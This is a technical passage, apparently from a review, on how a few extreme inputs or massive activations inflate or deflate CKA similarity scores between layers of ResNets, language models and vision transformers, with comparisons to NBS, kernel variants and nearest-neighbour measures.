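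High CKA between layers can also arise without any outliers, because residual connections make each layer's representation a running total. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, analyse an idealised network in which every layer adds an update of the same size and shape that is uncorrelated with all the others. Under their assumptions, the covariance between layers $l$ and $m$, with $l<m$, is the covariance of one update multiplied by $l$, and CKA works out as

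$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{l^2}{l\,m}=\frac{l}{m}.$$

Layers 200 and 250 would score 0.8, although the 50 updates between them have nothing in common with the earlier ones. The score falls gradually as the gap between the layers grows relative to their depth, and this pattern does not come from a small group of inputs.

Gahtan and colleagues then measured CKA between the layers of 16 language models on 10,000 passages of text. They combined each model's scores into a single number. By this measure, the layers were more similar than in the idealised network in 15 of the 16 models. When they removed the first principal component from each layer, as Nguyen and colleagues had done in ResNets, this was true of all 16. The high similarity in these language models therefore does not depend on the first component, whereas the block in ResNets nearly disappeared without it.

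## How seeds and training methods change the dominant images

The exclusion test does not show why these images are extreme. The block could be a measurement artifact that appears because linear CKA gives enormous weight to a few images that happen to be in the test set. Or these networks may really respond far more strongly to some images than to others, in which case CKA reflects a real property of the networks. In their 2022 paper, Nguyen and colleagues also compared random seeds, followed networks through training and changed the training method, and these experiments are relevant to both explanations.

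### Blue in one network, white in another

Two ResNet-164 networks differed only in their seed, but the dominant images had blue backgrounds in one and white backgrounds in the other. Inside the block, CKA scores between layers of the same network were near 1, but scores between the two networks were very low.

Nguyen and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2020, before they knew about the dominant images. For a small network, the standard-width ResNet-38, a heatmap comparing layers across two seeds looked much like one comparing layers within a single network. For wide and deep networks, layers outside the block were still somewhat similar between seeds, but layers inside it were "highly dissimilar". The researchers concluded that each network's block representations were unique to it.

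Outliers can explain both the high scores and the low ones. An image with a blue background is a shared outlier for any two layers in the first network's block. If we compare one of those layers with a layer of the second network, the same image becomes an unshared outlier and lowers the score. Suppose that a share $f$ of the images is dominant in one network and a share $g$ in the other, with no overlap, and that each first principal component only separates the dominant images from the rest. The squared cosine between the two components is then

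$$\langle u_X^1,u_Y^1\rangle^2=\frac{fg}{(1-f)(1-g)}.$$

If both shares are 10%, this is about 0.01.

In the previous section's example, two layers scored 0.91 because they shared a first component with half of the variance, although the ten directions in the other half were unrelated. Now reverse the example, so that the first components are unrelated and everything else is identical:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{0.5^2/10}{0.5^2+0.5^2/10}\approx 0.09.$$

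Two networks could therefore match on all the remaining variation and still score 0.09. If images with blue backgrounds had dominated in both, the networks could have scored 0.91 with nothing else in common. Inside a block, the score between two seeds may depend mostly on whether images with the same background dominate in both networks.

### Do large networks differ from seed to seed?

The 2020 heatmaps show that the largest component of a large network's representations differs each time we train it, but they don't show whether the representations of ordinary images also differ. We could test this by removing the images that dominate either network and recomputing the scores between the two networks. The exclusion test in the 2022 paper does not settle the question because it recomputed heatmaps within single networks.

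Other comparisons between seeds suggest, by contrast, that a large network does not have to look unique to its seed. Kornblith and colleagues found in 2019 that wider networks learn more similar representations, according to CKA. Their networks may not have had dominant images, which would explain the difference, but this is a guess. Ding and colleagues compared five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their seed. According to CKA, layer 7 of one model was closer to layer 7 of the other than to its own layers 4 or 10.

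Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, froze two trained networks and joined the early layers of one to the late layers of the other through a small trainable linear layer. If the error on test images hardly rises, the late layers can use the other network's representation. When they joined two ResNet-164 networks from different seeds at various depths, the error on CIFAR-10 stayed close to that of the original networks. Across all the architectures they tried, the error rose by at most about 3 percentage points. The linear layer alone could not have kept the error low, because the error was high when the early layers came from an untrained network, especially if the join was at a late layer. Bansal and colleagues cite the 2020 heatmaps between seeds as a case where CKA rates representations as dissimilar when intuitively they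 should be similar.

This result is weaker evidence about the block than it looks. Bansal and colleagues used a different learning-rate schedule and weaker weight decay than Nguyen and colleagues, so their ResNet-164 networks may not have had a block at all. The trainable layer can also shrink any direction, including one along which a few images lie very far from the rest, so two networks with different dominant images could easily pass the test. The result does support the claim that the information needed to classify most images is compatible between seeds.

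Comparing seeds with linear CKA remains common. *FlowGenesis* (2026), which studies networks that organise their own architecture, uses it on 1,000 randomly chosen test examples. It also reports how often the networks predict the same class, which is useful alongside CKA because every example counts equally. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how sensitive training is to its starting conditions, reports the angle whose cosine is linear CKA. Outliers still affect this angle because it only restates the score on another scale, where 0.09 becomes about 85 degrees out of a possible 90.

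*POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks forget selected data, defends the practice on the grounds that dot products between examples are far more stable across seeds than raw activations. That may well be true of most examples, but the dot products that contribute most to the score change between the two ResNet-164 networks, because they come from blue images in one and white images in the other.

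### The dominant images change during training

The first principal component becomes large very early in training. Nguyen and colleagues found that in a ResNet-110, it began to explain most of the variance in the layers at around step 30. At their usual batch size of 128, the network had trained on fewer than 4,000 of the 50,000 training images by then, so it can't have needed repeated passes over particular images to develop this component.

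Some of the block was visible after the first epoch (one pass through the training data), and the heatmap hardly changed after epoch 20 of 300. But when Nguyen and colleagues compared earlier versions of the network with the finished one, the representations in the block's layers were quite dissimilar, especially in the first half of training, and different images were dominant. In a second ResNet-110, the block settled slightly later and the early versions were even less like the final one.

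A heatmap can stay the same while the dominant images change because it only compares layers at one moment. A block appears as long as the layers have the same outliers, whichever images those are. If images with white backgrounds replaced those with blue backgrounds as the outliers in every layer at once, the heatmap would look the same.

Nguyen and colleagues followed one image that was dominant at the end of a ResNet-164's training. Its projection on the first component was small at the start and dropped again at epochs 120 and 240, as did its activation norms. At those points, the network's layers were highly dissimilar to those of the finished network. By epoch 240, the cosine schedule had reduced the learning rate to about a tenth of its starting value. Someone comparing epochs 240 and 300 might conclude that the network had reorganised itself late in training, when perhaps only the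 dominant images had changed. In a ResNet-38 with ten times the standard width, the image they followed was not extreme until about epoch 90. They plotted only one image for each network, so we don't know how typical these histories are.

Rosenfeld and Risteski describe a process that could produce such swings. Images of planes and images of other things in front of a blue sky pull the weights in opposite directions, so the network's use of the sky oscillates and can shrink and later return. When they changed the architecture or the training settings, the patterns involved and their order of appearance changed, but the oscillation always occurred. They did not track dominant images, so the connection is a conjecture.

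The differences between seeds also emerge near the start of training. Nguyen and colleagues attribute them to both the initial weights and the batches of images the network receives. Keeping one fixed while varying the other would show how much each contributes.

### Training networks without a dominant component

If the block comes from one oversized component, penalizing that component should remove the block, so Nguyen and colleagues added such a penalty to the training loss. Computing the exact first component of every layer at every step would be slow, so they estimated its variance by power iteration. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by $\tilde X^\top\tilde X$, where $\tilde X$ is the centered activation matrix of a batch. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the direction in which the activations vary most, so the vector gradually turns towards that direction.

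They did only one multiplication per training step $t$, starting from the vector left over from the step before:

$$v_t=\tilde X_t^\top\tilde X_t\,u_{t-1},\qquad \lambda_t=\|v_t\|,\qquad u_t=\frac{v_t}{\lambda_t}.$$

One multiplication can be enough because the network changes little between steps, so the old vector is usually close to the right direction already. The length $\lambda_t$ estimates the largest eigenvalue, and it never overestimates it when $u_{t-1}$ has length 1. Dividing by the total variance gives the first component's share, and the penalty is

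$$\alpha\,\max\!\left(\frac{\lambda_t}{\|\tilde X_t\|_F^2}-0.2,\;0\right).$$

The penalty is zero until the share exceeds 20%, a threshold the researchers based on networks without a block. They tried strengths $\alpha$ of 0.1, 1 and 10, and applied the penalty only to ReLU layers from the second stage onwards, where blocks usually appear.

The block disappeared, although the 20% limit did not guarantee that it would. If two layers share a component with 20% of the variance, CKA is 0.38 when the rest lies in ten unrelated directions, but 0.86 when it lies in 100.

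Four other changes to training also weakened or removed the block:

- Colour augmentation randomly drops colour channels from the training images and varies their brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. It reduced the block, as we would expect if the network had been responding to background colour. But it also makes the training data more varied, and blocks are less common when a network has more data for its size.
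- Shake-Shake regularisation gives the network three branches and combines them in random proportions during training. It eliminated the block at every network size they examined.
- Transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on other data, reduced the block, although the largest network still had one.
- Training with batches of 16 images instead of 128 greatly reduced the block, especially in deep networks. (This is separate from the batch size used to compute CKA.)

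Networks trained with the penalty, Shake-Shake or transfer learning were also more similar between seeds, as we would expect if unshared outliers had been lowering the between-seed scores. But these methods change the whole training process, so they may also have made the representations of ordinary images more alike. The transfer learning result has a simpler explanation, because runs that start from the same pretrained weights are already similar before fine-tuning. The penalty gives the best evidence because it acts directly on the first component.

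### What the accuracies say about the dominant images

The penalty did not reduce average test accuracy in any of the 14 combinations of network and dataset that Nguyen and colleagues report. The table gives six of them.

| Training data | Network | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-38, ten times as wide | 95.7% | 95.9% |
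| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-218 | 74.1% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-38, ten times as wide | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-38, ten times as wide | 80.3% | 81.4% |

On the full CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy rose by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, or 10 to 20 test images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-100 and the reduced training set, the gains were 0.6 to 1.4 points. Nguyen and colleagues warn against concluding that dominant images harm a network and that removing their influence helps, because any method aimed at the block may affect accuracy in other ways. A penalty on one large component might help simply by forcing the network to use more directions. Networks trained with the penalty also had an extra setting to tune.

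The absence of a loss is the firmer result, and it counts against the idea that these networks need their extreme responses. Together with the changes between seeds and during training, it suggests that which images become dominant depends a good deal on chance. But the responses are not an artefact of CKA. The dominant images are ordinary test images, and their activation norms are large whether or not CKA is computed. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the block comes from real, simple properties of the dataset, such as background colour, rather than noise. In that respect the high and low scores are accurate, but they do not describe how the networks represent most images.

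The accuracies also don't show that background colour is useless to these networks. The penalty only limits how much variance one component can explain, so a network can still represent the background and use it to classify images. One could test whether the penalty changes how much a network relies on the background by measuring accuracy separately on images whose background is unusual for their class, such as birds in front of a bright blue sky.

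## Transformers, language models and comparisons across architectures

Nguyen and colleagues found dominant images in convolutional networks trained on small datasets. Transformers also produce extreme activations, and researchers have described their origins in some detail. Those descriptions don't cover CKA, so most of what we can say about how these activations affect the score is inferred from the algebra.

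### Massive activations

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which holds one vector per token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a few enormous values in this stream. In Meta's language model LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was 2,622 in a hidden state with a median magnitude of 0.2. The paper calls an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

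These values always appear in the same few channels, such as 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B. Which tokens have them depends on the model. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, only the first token of a sequence does. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period or line break does as well. In Mixtral-8x7B, so do other punctuation marks and words like "and" and "of". LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B also have extreme feature dimensions, but not in the same channels as these values.

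*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations arise and disappear. One or two early blocks add the huge values to the residual stream, which carries them through the middle of the network until a few late blocks cancel them with values of the opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 64 blocks if attention and feed-forward blocks are counted separately, the values appear in block 4 and vanish in block 62.

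The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward block amplifies strongly. In each of the seven models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first. After amplification, the vectors of the affected tokens point in almost the same direction.

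*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba. A single layer makes the first token's activation vector hundreds or thousands of times larger than the other tokens' vectors, and the direction of that vector then stays nearly the same across later layers and different texts. If each token has its own row in the activation matrix, these first tokens are aligned outliers shared by all the middle layers.

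Unlike the dominant component in ResNets, massive activations are hard to remove from a trained model without harming it. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead changed almost nothing, so they seem to act as constants. An analyst can still leave the affected tokens out of a CKA calculation, because deleting rows from a saved activation matrix doesn't affect the model.

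### When a few tokens can set the score

Suppose we cut text into sequences of 512 tokens, each with one extreme token, and give every token its own row. If the ordinary tokens have a participation ratio of 25, the threshold for aligned outliers is about 10 times the typical norm. Centering barely reduces the outliers' effect, because only one row in 512 is extreme.

An activation that barely counts as massive can reach this threshold. In a model with 4,096 channels and normally distributed ordinary activations, a typical token's norm is about 95 times the median activation. One activation at 1,000 times the median therefore gives its token about 10.5 times the typical norm.

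The table applies the same reasoning to three models that Sun and colleagues measured in 2024. The last column is an estimate from the magnitudes they report and leaves out extreme feature dimensions. Including them would lower the ratios somewhat.

| Model | Largest activation | Relative to the median activation | Norm of its token, relative to typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 13,000 times | about 110 times |
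| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 3,200 times | about 26 times |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 24,000 times | about 180 times |

The multiples of the median overstate how much larger the extreme tokens' norms are, because a token's norm combines thousands of channels. Even so, all three models are past the threshold. If two layers had unrelated representations of the ordinary tokens but shared one extreme token per 512, their CKA would be about 0.98 at the LLaMA2-13B ratio and above 0.99 at the LLaMA2-7B ratio. If the layers represented the ordinary tokens identically and only one layer had the extreme tokens, CKA would be about 0.15 and 0.01, respectively. These scores are calculated rather than measured and, like the threshold formula, leave out the products between extreme and ordinary tokens. The second pair also assumes that the first tokens didn't already stand out in the other layer.

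Longer sequences weaken the effect. With one extreme token in 4,096, the threshold rises to about 29 times the typical norm, slightly above the ratio for LLaMA2-13B but far below the ratio for LLaMA2-7B.

The algebra also predicts that the layers with massive activations will form one large block in a token-level heatmap, and that the few layers before and after the block will have low similarity to it.

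### Blocks in the Pythia models

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) report a similar pattern in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*. They computed CKA within and between Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the layers fell into three groups: the first three, the last one, and those in between. CKA was relatively high within each group and relatively low between groups.

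Brown and colleagues measured the scores but did not test whether a few tokens produced the groups, so the link to massive activations is an inference. They took activations from the residual stream, where massive activations occur, after each layer had added its output, and they gave each token its own row.

They took activations from the residual stream, where massive activations occur, after each layer had added its output, and gave each token its own row.

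Brown and colleagues' choice of estimator complicates the explanation. They used the unbiased estimator on batches that each contained a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. If only the first token is extreme, each batch has a lone outlier, which can lower an unbiased score but hardly raise it. For example, two layers might be identical except that the first token has 110 times the typical norm in one of them. They would score about 0.2 if the ordinary tokens' variance were spread evenly over 25 directions, including that of the first token. If a punctuation mark in the same sequence is also extreme, the two tokens form an aligned pair, which can raise the score as well as lower it. Brown and colleagues averaged over 1,000 batches, but averaging does not correct the score when every batch has the same problem.

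Two findings suggest that a few tokens do not completely determine the scores. Brown and colleagues describe similarity in the 6.9-billion-parameter model as changing gradually with the distance between layers, whereas a score fixed by the same few tokens would stay nearly flat across the middle of the network. Gahtan and colleagues find that similarity between layers of language models remains high after the first principal component is removed.

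The Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters was an exception. Its middle layers had low CKA with those of every other Pythia model with at least a billion parameters that Brown and colleagues compared, and its early group had two layers instead of three. Its performance was not unusual, since Pythia models predict text steadily better as they get larger. Brown and colleagues suggest that the cause may be its unusually small attention heads, which have 80 dimensions rather than the 128 or 256 in the other large models.

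Head size could affect CKA through massive activations. In the 2026 paper, Sun and colleagues trained language models with different head sizes, and the largest activation rose from 291 with 8 dimensions per head to 2,112 with 64 and 3,818 with 128. For Pythia, this explanation is a conjecture, and a model with 80 dimensions per head would probably still have large spikes. Comparing the norms of individual tokens across the Pythia models would be an easy way to check.

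### First tokens, last tokens and averages

A massive activation can dominate one token-level comparison and disappear from another. All the effects below are inferred from the algebra and the reported activations.

If we keep only the first token of each text, the massive activations are nearly the same in every row, and centering removes most of them. Some models put an identical start token before every text. These models process each token without seeing later ones, so the first token's vector is exactly the same for all texts. Centering then leaves a matrix of zeros, for which CKA is undefined.

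Without a fixed start token, activations can still be large after centering. Across 100 sequences, the two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B had standard deviations of 141 and 83, which together amount to about seven times the norm of an ordinary token. The two activations keep a nearly fixed ratio, so the variation lies mostly along one direction. That direction could dominate a first-token comparison even if no single text is an outlier. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviations were only 14.6 and 8.0, so centering would remove nearly all of the problem.

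Averaging over tokens helps only if all texts have the same length and the same number of extreme tokens. In a model like Mixtral, where punctuation and common words can have massive activations, one text could have more extreme tokens than another of the same length because it has more commas. CKA between two layers might then be high partly because the averaged activations in both layers vary with the amount of punctuation.

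The last token is usually a safer choice, provided it isn't one of the affected punctuation marks. Massive activations elsewhere can still affect it through attention, but Sun and colleagues found that their contribution is nearly identical across tokens and similar across inputs, and centering removes the part that is constant.

Another option is to take activations after normalisation. Most current language models normalise each token's vector before a block uses it. Apart from a learned scaling of the channels, this gives every token the same norm, so a first token can no longer have 100 times the typical norm. It can still point in an unusual direction, and the scores describe the block's normalised input rather than the residual stream.

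### A score of 0.98 with an untrained network

In *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) report a measured case of inflated CKA. Their method converts one network into another by replacing one part at a time and training each new part to have high CKA with the part it replaces. In one experiment, they trained each block of GPT-2 Small to match three blocks of GPT-2 Large.

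The biased CKA between the untrained small blocks and the trained large ones started at 0.98, so training could hardly raise it, and the converted model improved very little. Subramaniam and colleagues plotted the entries of the Gram matrices for batches of 256 examples and found a few values much higher than the rest. They attribute these to the diagonal, and switched to the unbiased estimator. The converted model then reached a perplexity of 25.0 (lower is better), compared with 28.0 for a small model trained without the matching step and 22.1 for GPT-2 Large.

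Ordinary estimator bias is a more likely explanation for the 0.98 than GPT-2's massive activations. Subramaniam and colleagues scaled every row to length 1 before computing CKA, so no example entered the calculation with a huge norm. They also flattened the token dimension. If each row joined the vectors of all 128 tokens in a text, it had at least 98,304 values. For 256 such rows, the approximation for random data gives a biased CKA above 0.99, even between unrelated networks.

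Outliers can still occur after row scaling, because centering comes afterwards. If almost all rows point in nearly the same direction, centering makes them very short and leaves a single row that points elsewhere much longer than the rest. The switch to the unbiased estimator would also have removed most of the effect of one such row. The experiment therefore shows that an untrained network can get a near-perfect score, but it does not show that a few examples were responsible.

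Subramaniam and colleagues found that the unbiased version gave similar or worse results in the other conversions, such as turning an image classifier into a network without convolutions.

### Choosing layers for a compressed model

Researchers sometimes exclude certain activations from CKA comparisons because they expect outliers there. In *Beyond Output Matching*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compress language models by storing numbers with 4 bits, then train the compressed model to match the original's outputs. They add a CKA term to the training loss to make the internal representations match too. They leave out activations taken just before normalisation, giving as a reason that these are strongly affected by the scale of the residual stream and by outliers from the compression. They do not report testing this.

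The exclusion may not remove massive activations. Tu and colleagues computed CKA over all tokens at the output of each decoder block, after the block had added its update. In a standard transformer, that output is the residual stream, where Shi and colleagues found massive first-token activations in Qwen3-4B. Tu and colleagues compressed two models, one of which is a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B.

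Massive activations could produce the pattern in their scores for this model. After training on outputs alone, CKA with the original averaged 0.98 over all 36 layers but was only 0.86 in the last. If the massive activations vanish near the end, as they do in the related Qwen3 8B, the last layer's score would reflect ordinary tokens, while extreme tokens shared by both models could keep the scores of earlier layers high.

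A simpler explanation is that small differences build up from layer to layer. The other model, Nemotron 3 Nano, also had lower scores in some of its middle layers, so extreme tokens had not determined every score there. In any case, the CKA term raised the compressed Qwen model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 68.5% to 72.3%. Recomputing the scores without the first token of each sequence would show how much of the reported similarity comes from ordinary tokens.

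### Comparing different architectures

Two language models can perform equally well and have very different massive activations. In their 2026 experiments, Sun and colleagues changed how a model normalises its activations, and the largest activation fell from 3,818 to between 92 and 520, while perplexity stayed between 9.8 and 10.1. In a token-level CKA comparison, the standard model's extreme tokens would be outliers that the other model lacks, and they could make the two models look unrelated. This is again an inference, because the experiments did not measure CKA.

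Even two models from the same family may not share all their extreme tokens. LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at the first token and the first period, while LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token. The four largest values in LLaMA2-7B appear to belong to two tokens with norms of about 3,040 and 930. If the extreme tokens alone determined the score, CKA between the models would be about 0.91 if the first token had the larger norm and about 0.09 if the period did, regardless of how similarly the models represented the other tokens.

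In 2024, Sun and colleagues found massive activations in two of the three large vision transformers they examined. These occurred in fixed channels and only in later layers, but the affected patch varied from image to image. Averaging over patches would make them nearly constant across images, so centering would remove them. If we instead join all of an image's patch vectors into one row, the massive activations land in different columns for different images, and centering cannot remove them.

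CKA could then depend on which images have their extreme patch in the same position. If each image has 256 patches, with one extreme patch at a random position, and the participation ratio is 25, this effect would begin to dominate the score when the extreme patch has about 29 times the norm of a typical patch. Deleting a few images would not reveal the effect, because it can occur without any image being an outlier.

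*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), by Raghu and colleagues, is the best-known comparison between the two architectures. Brown and colleagues summarise it as finding that vision transformers have much more uniform representations across their layers than ResNets. They suspect that the large blocks in Pythia are another instance of this uniformity and that it holds for transformers in general, but they call this speculation and compared no other architectures.

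A heatmap alone doesn't show whether a few extreme images or patches contribute to that uniformity. Davari and colleagues changed a vision transformer's heatmap with little loss of accuracy in most cases, so the pattern is not a reliable guide to function either. Jacobs and colleagues found better evidence that layers in some vision transformers really are similar by swapping layers, but they didn't check the CKA scores in the 2021 comparison or the contrast with ResNets.

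To check that contrast, we would need to recompute both sets of heatmaps without the most extreme images, and also without the most extreme patches in the transformers. We would need to test the ResNets as well because they can have dominant images.

### Results that other methods support

Concern about outliers does not overturn every CKA result. Jones and colleagues (2022) claimed, largely on evidence from CKA, that image classifiers become highly similar when trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause mistakes. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with three other measures, partly because of the problems that Davari, Nguyen and their colleagues had described.

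Klabunde and colleagues compared models of different architectures at the layer just before the classifier. On ImageNet, more robust models had more similar representations by all four measures. One of the measures counts how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours two models share, so a few extreme images could not have produced the trend. They conclude that the relation between robustness and similarity is unlikely to depend on CKA.

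Some of the other measures gave lower similarity scores than CKA, so the agreement supports the trend more than the exact values. Changing the dataset made a bigger difference. On CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the nearest-neighbour measure showed a significant relation between robustness and similarity for ordinary images.

The models' predictions did not converge either. On ordinary images, the predictions of robust models matched less often as robustness increased, even on ImageNet, where the models' representations became more similar. Klabunde and colleagues traced the differences to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer made the predictions more alike. An error in the CKA trend was therefore not the main problem for the original claim.

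In a second example, Brown and colleagues compared copies of the language model BERT that were all fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had similar accuracy on ordinary test examples, but some failed badly on examples where the words shared by the two sentences were misleading. The successful and unsuccessful copies differed mainly in their later layers, as measured by CKA.

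Joining the early layers of one copy directly to the late layers of another led to the same conclusion. Accuracy hardly changed when the join was early, but it fell when a late join combined a successful copy with an unsuccessful one. This test measures accuracy, so its result does not depend on a few large activations.

The joined networks support the conclusion about where the copies diverge, but the CKA scores call for more caution. Brown and colleagues padded each input to 512 tokens and gave every token its own row. The task uses short pairs of sentences, so padding probably made up most of the rows unless they excluded it. The scores could then depend heavily on the difference between padding and text.

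## How other kernels and similarity measures respond to the same outliers

A second similarity measure is a useful check on CKA only if extreme inputs affect it differently. Many alternatives limit the effect of these inputs, but in doing so they all discard some information about size or distance.

### Cosine and Gaussian kernels

Nguyen and colleagues repeated their layer comparisons with two other kernels. The cosine kernel divides each dot product by the lengths of the two activation vectors. The Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, turns the distance between two inputs into a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance grows. They set its bandwidth to between 0.2 and 10 times the median distance between inputs. A few outliers hardly change this median.

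They then computed the Gram matrices of a single batch of 128 images at a layer inside the block. In the linear version, the similarities between dominant images were far larger than all the others. The cosine version showed two groups, dominant and ordinary, with high similarity within each group and low similarity between them. In the Gaussian version, the dominant images were dissimilar both to the ordinary images and to one another. Their activations point in similar directions but have different norms, so they lie far apart.

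The cosine kernel ignores norms, so a group's influence depends on its size instead. If a share $f$ of the images forms a separate group, the split adds an amount proportional to $f^2(1-f)^2$ to the squared size of the centered Gram matrix. For the same gap between groups, the 14 dominant images in the wide network's batch would therefore add about 40 times as much as the 2 in the deep network's batch. Under the linear kernel, larger norms can make up for a group's small size.

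The Gaussian kernel puts a ceiling on how extreme a lone input can be. It maps every input to a vector of length 1, as noted earlier, and any two inputs that are far apart get nearly perpendicular vectors. Suppose that ordinary inputs all lie about one median distance apart and that the bandwidth is $c$ times this distance. Their similarity to one another is then $\kappa=e^{-1/(2c^2)}$. After centering, an ordinary input has squared norm $1-\kappa$, and an input infinitely far from the others has squared norm $1+\kappa$. Relative to the typical norm, the outlier's norm is at most

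$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\kappa}{1-\kappa}},$$

which is about 2 at the median bandwidth, 10 at five times the median and 20 at ten times. A narrow bandwidth therefore protects against a lone outlier, while a wide one lets it grow almost as large as the linear kernel would.

A group of outliers still has some influence. Even outliers far from one another lie on the far side of the same mean, so at the median bandwidth their centered vectors have a cosine of about 0.38. This may be why the Gaussian heatmaps also had blocks, although weaker than those in the linear heatmaps.

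The heatmaps looked much the same with every kernel for the small ResNet-38, but they differed considerably for the wide and deep networks, mainly because the kernels handled the dominant images differently. When Nguyen and colleagues removed those images, the differences between kernels became about as small as in the small network.

### Adding singular values instead of squaring them

Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation onto another, has a close relative with almost the same formula as CKA, the normalised Bures similarity (NBS):

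$$\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\sqrt{\|XX^\top\|_*\,\|YY^\top\|_*}},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}.$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The arccosine of NBS is the angular Procrustes distance.

This difference explains why, when Cloos and colleagues replaced one principal component of a recording with noise, CKA fell with the square of that component's variance and NBS only in proportion to it. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$, and let $Y$ be the copy in which noise has replaced component $k$. Written in terms of the principal components, the entries of $X^\top Y$ are

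$$\sqrt{\lambda_i\lambda_j}\,\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle.$$

For the untouched components, these entries are $\lambda_i$ on the diagonal and zero elsewhere. With many samples, the noise is nearly uncorrelated with every original component, so the entries involving it are close to zero. The singular values of $X^\top Y$ are then just the eigenvalues of the untouched components. NBS adds them up:

$$\mathrm{NBS}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

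CKA adds up their squares instead, which gives the earlier formula. An outlier's weight therefore grows with the square of its norm in NBS and with the fourth power in CKA. In NBS, $k$ outliers match the weight of all the ordinary inputs when their norm reaches $\sqrt{n/k}$ times the typical norm. For one outlier among 1,000 inputs, this is about 32 times, compared with 10 times for CKA in the earlier example. If 1% of the inputs are aligned outliers, the threshold is 10 times for NBS and 3.2 times for CKA.

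The table compares the two measures on that worked example, with 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons per layer. The NBS values are approximations, calculated the same way as the biased CKA values.

| Norm of the outlier, relative to typical | 10 times | 20 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated layers, one shared outlier, CKA | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Unrelated layers, one shared outlier, NBS | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
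| Identical layers, one input moved in one layer, CKA | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Identical layers, one input moved in one layer, NBS | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

NBS is clearly less sensitive to outliers, but an outlier's influence on it has no upper limit, so massive activations at 100 times the typical norm would dominate it too. It also has a higher baseline. Without any outlier, the two unrelated layers score about 0.27, compared with 0.09 for biased CKA. Gröger and colleagues likewise report that Procrustes-type measures give unrelated representations higher scores as the layers get wider.

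Taking the arccosine makes the measure more sensitive to small components, because the arccosine curve is very steep near 1. Replacing a component that holds 1% of the variance lowers NBS to 0.99, but the angular Procrustes score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, drops to 0.91. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the small components carry useful information or are mostly noise.

Cloos and colleagues also searched for artificial datasets that produced particular combinations of CKA and angular Procrustes scores when compared with one monkey recording. A high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but datasets with a high CKA could have a wide range of Procrustes scores. If two layers have high CKA but low Procrustes similarity, they probably match only on their largest components, whether those come from a few inputs or from many.

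### How a neighbour count can fail

Mutual nearest neighbours is a measure that ignores almost everything about distance. For each input, it finds the $k$ closest other inputs in each representation and counts how many appear on both lists:

$$\mathrm{MutualNN}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA) combines this idea with CKA. It sets every entry of the two Gram matrices to zero unless its two inputs are neighbours in both representations, then computes CKA from the remaining entries.

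When Soares and colleagues moved 2% of the data in a test, both measures fell almost to zero, as did CKA. We might expect a few outliers to have little effect on either measure. In mutual nearest neighbours, each input contributes at most $1/n$ to the score, and an outlier far from all the other inputs should not be among their nearest neighbours.

They ran the test on 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions, and on a vision transformer's representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They moved 2% of the points, each in a random direction, by a multiple of the average distance between points, and left the other 98% unchanged. They increased the multiple step by step and averaged the results over 20 runs.

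The neighbour measures fell because the code defined an input's "nearest" neighbours as those with the largest dot products with it. Soares and colleagues took this definition from the original implementation by Huh and colleagues. If an outlier lies at distance $M$ in direction $v$, its dot product with an ordinary input $x$ is roughly $M\langle x,v\rangle$. When $\langle x,v\rangle$ is positive, this grows without limit as the outlier moves away, so the outlier eventually ranks as the "nearest" neighbour of $x$.

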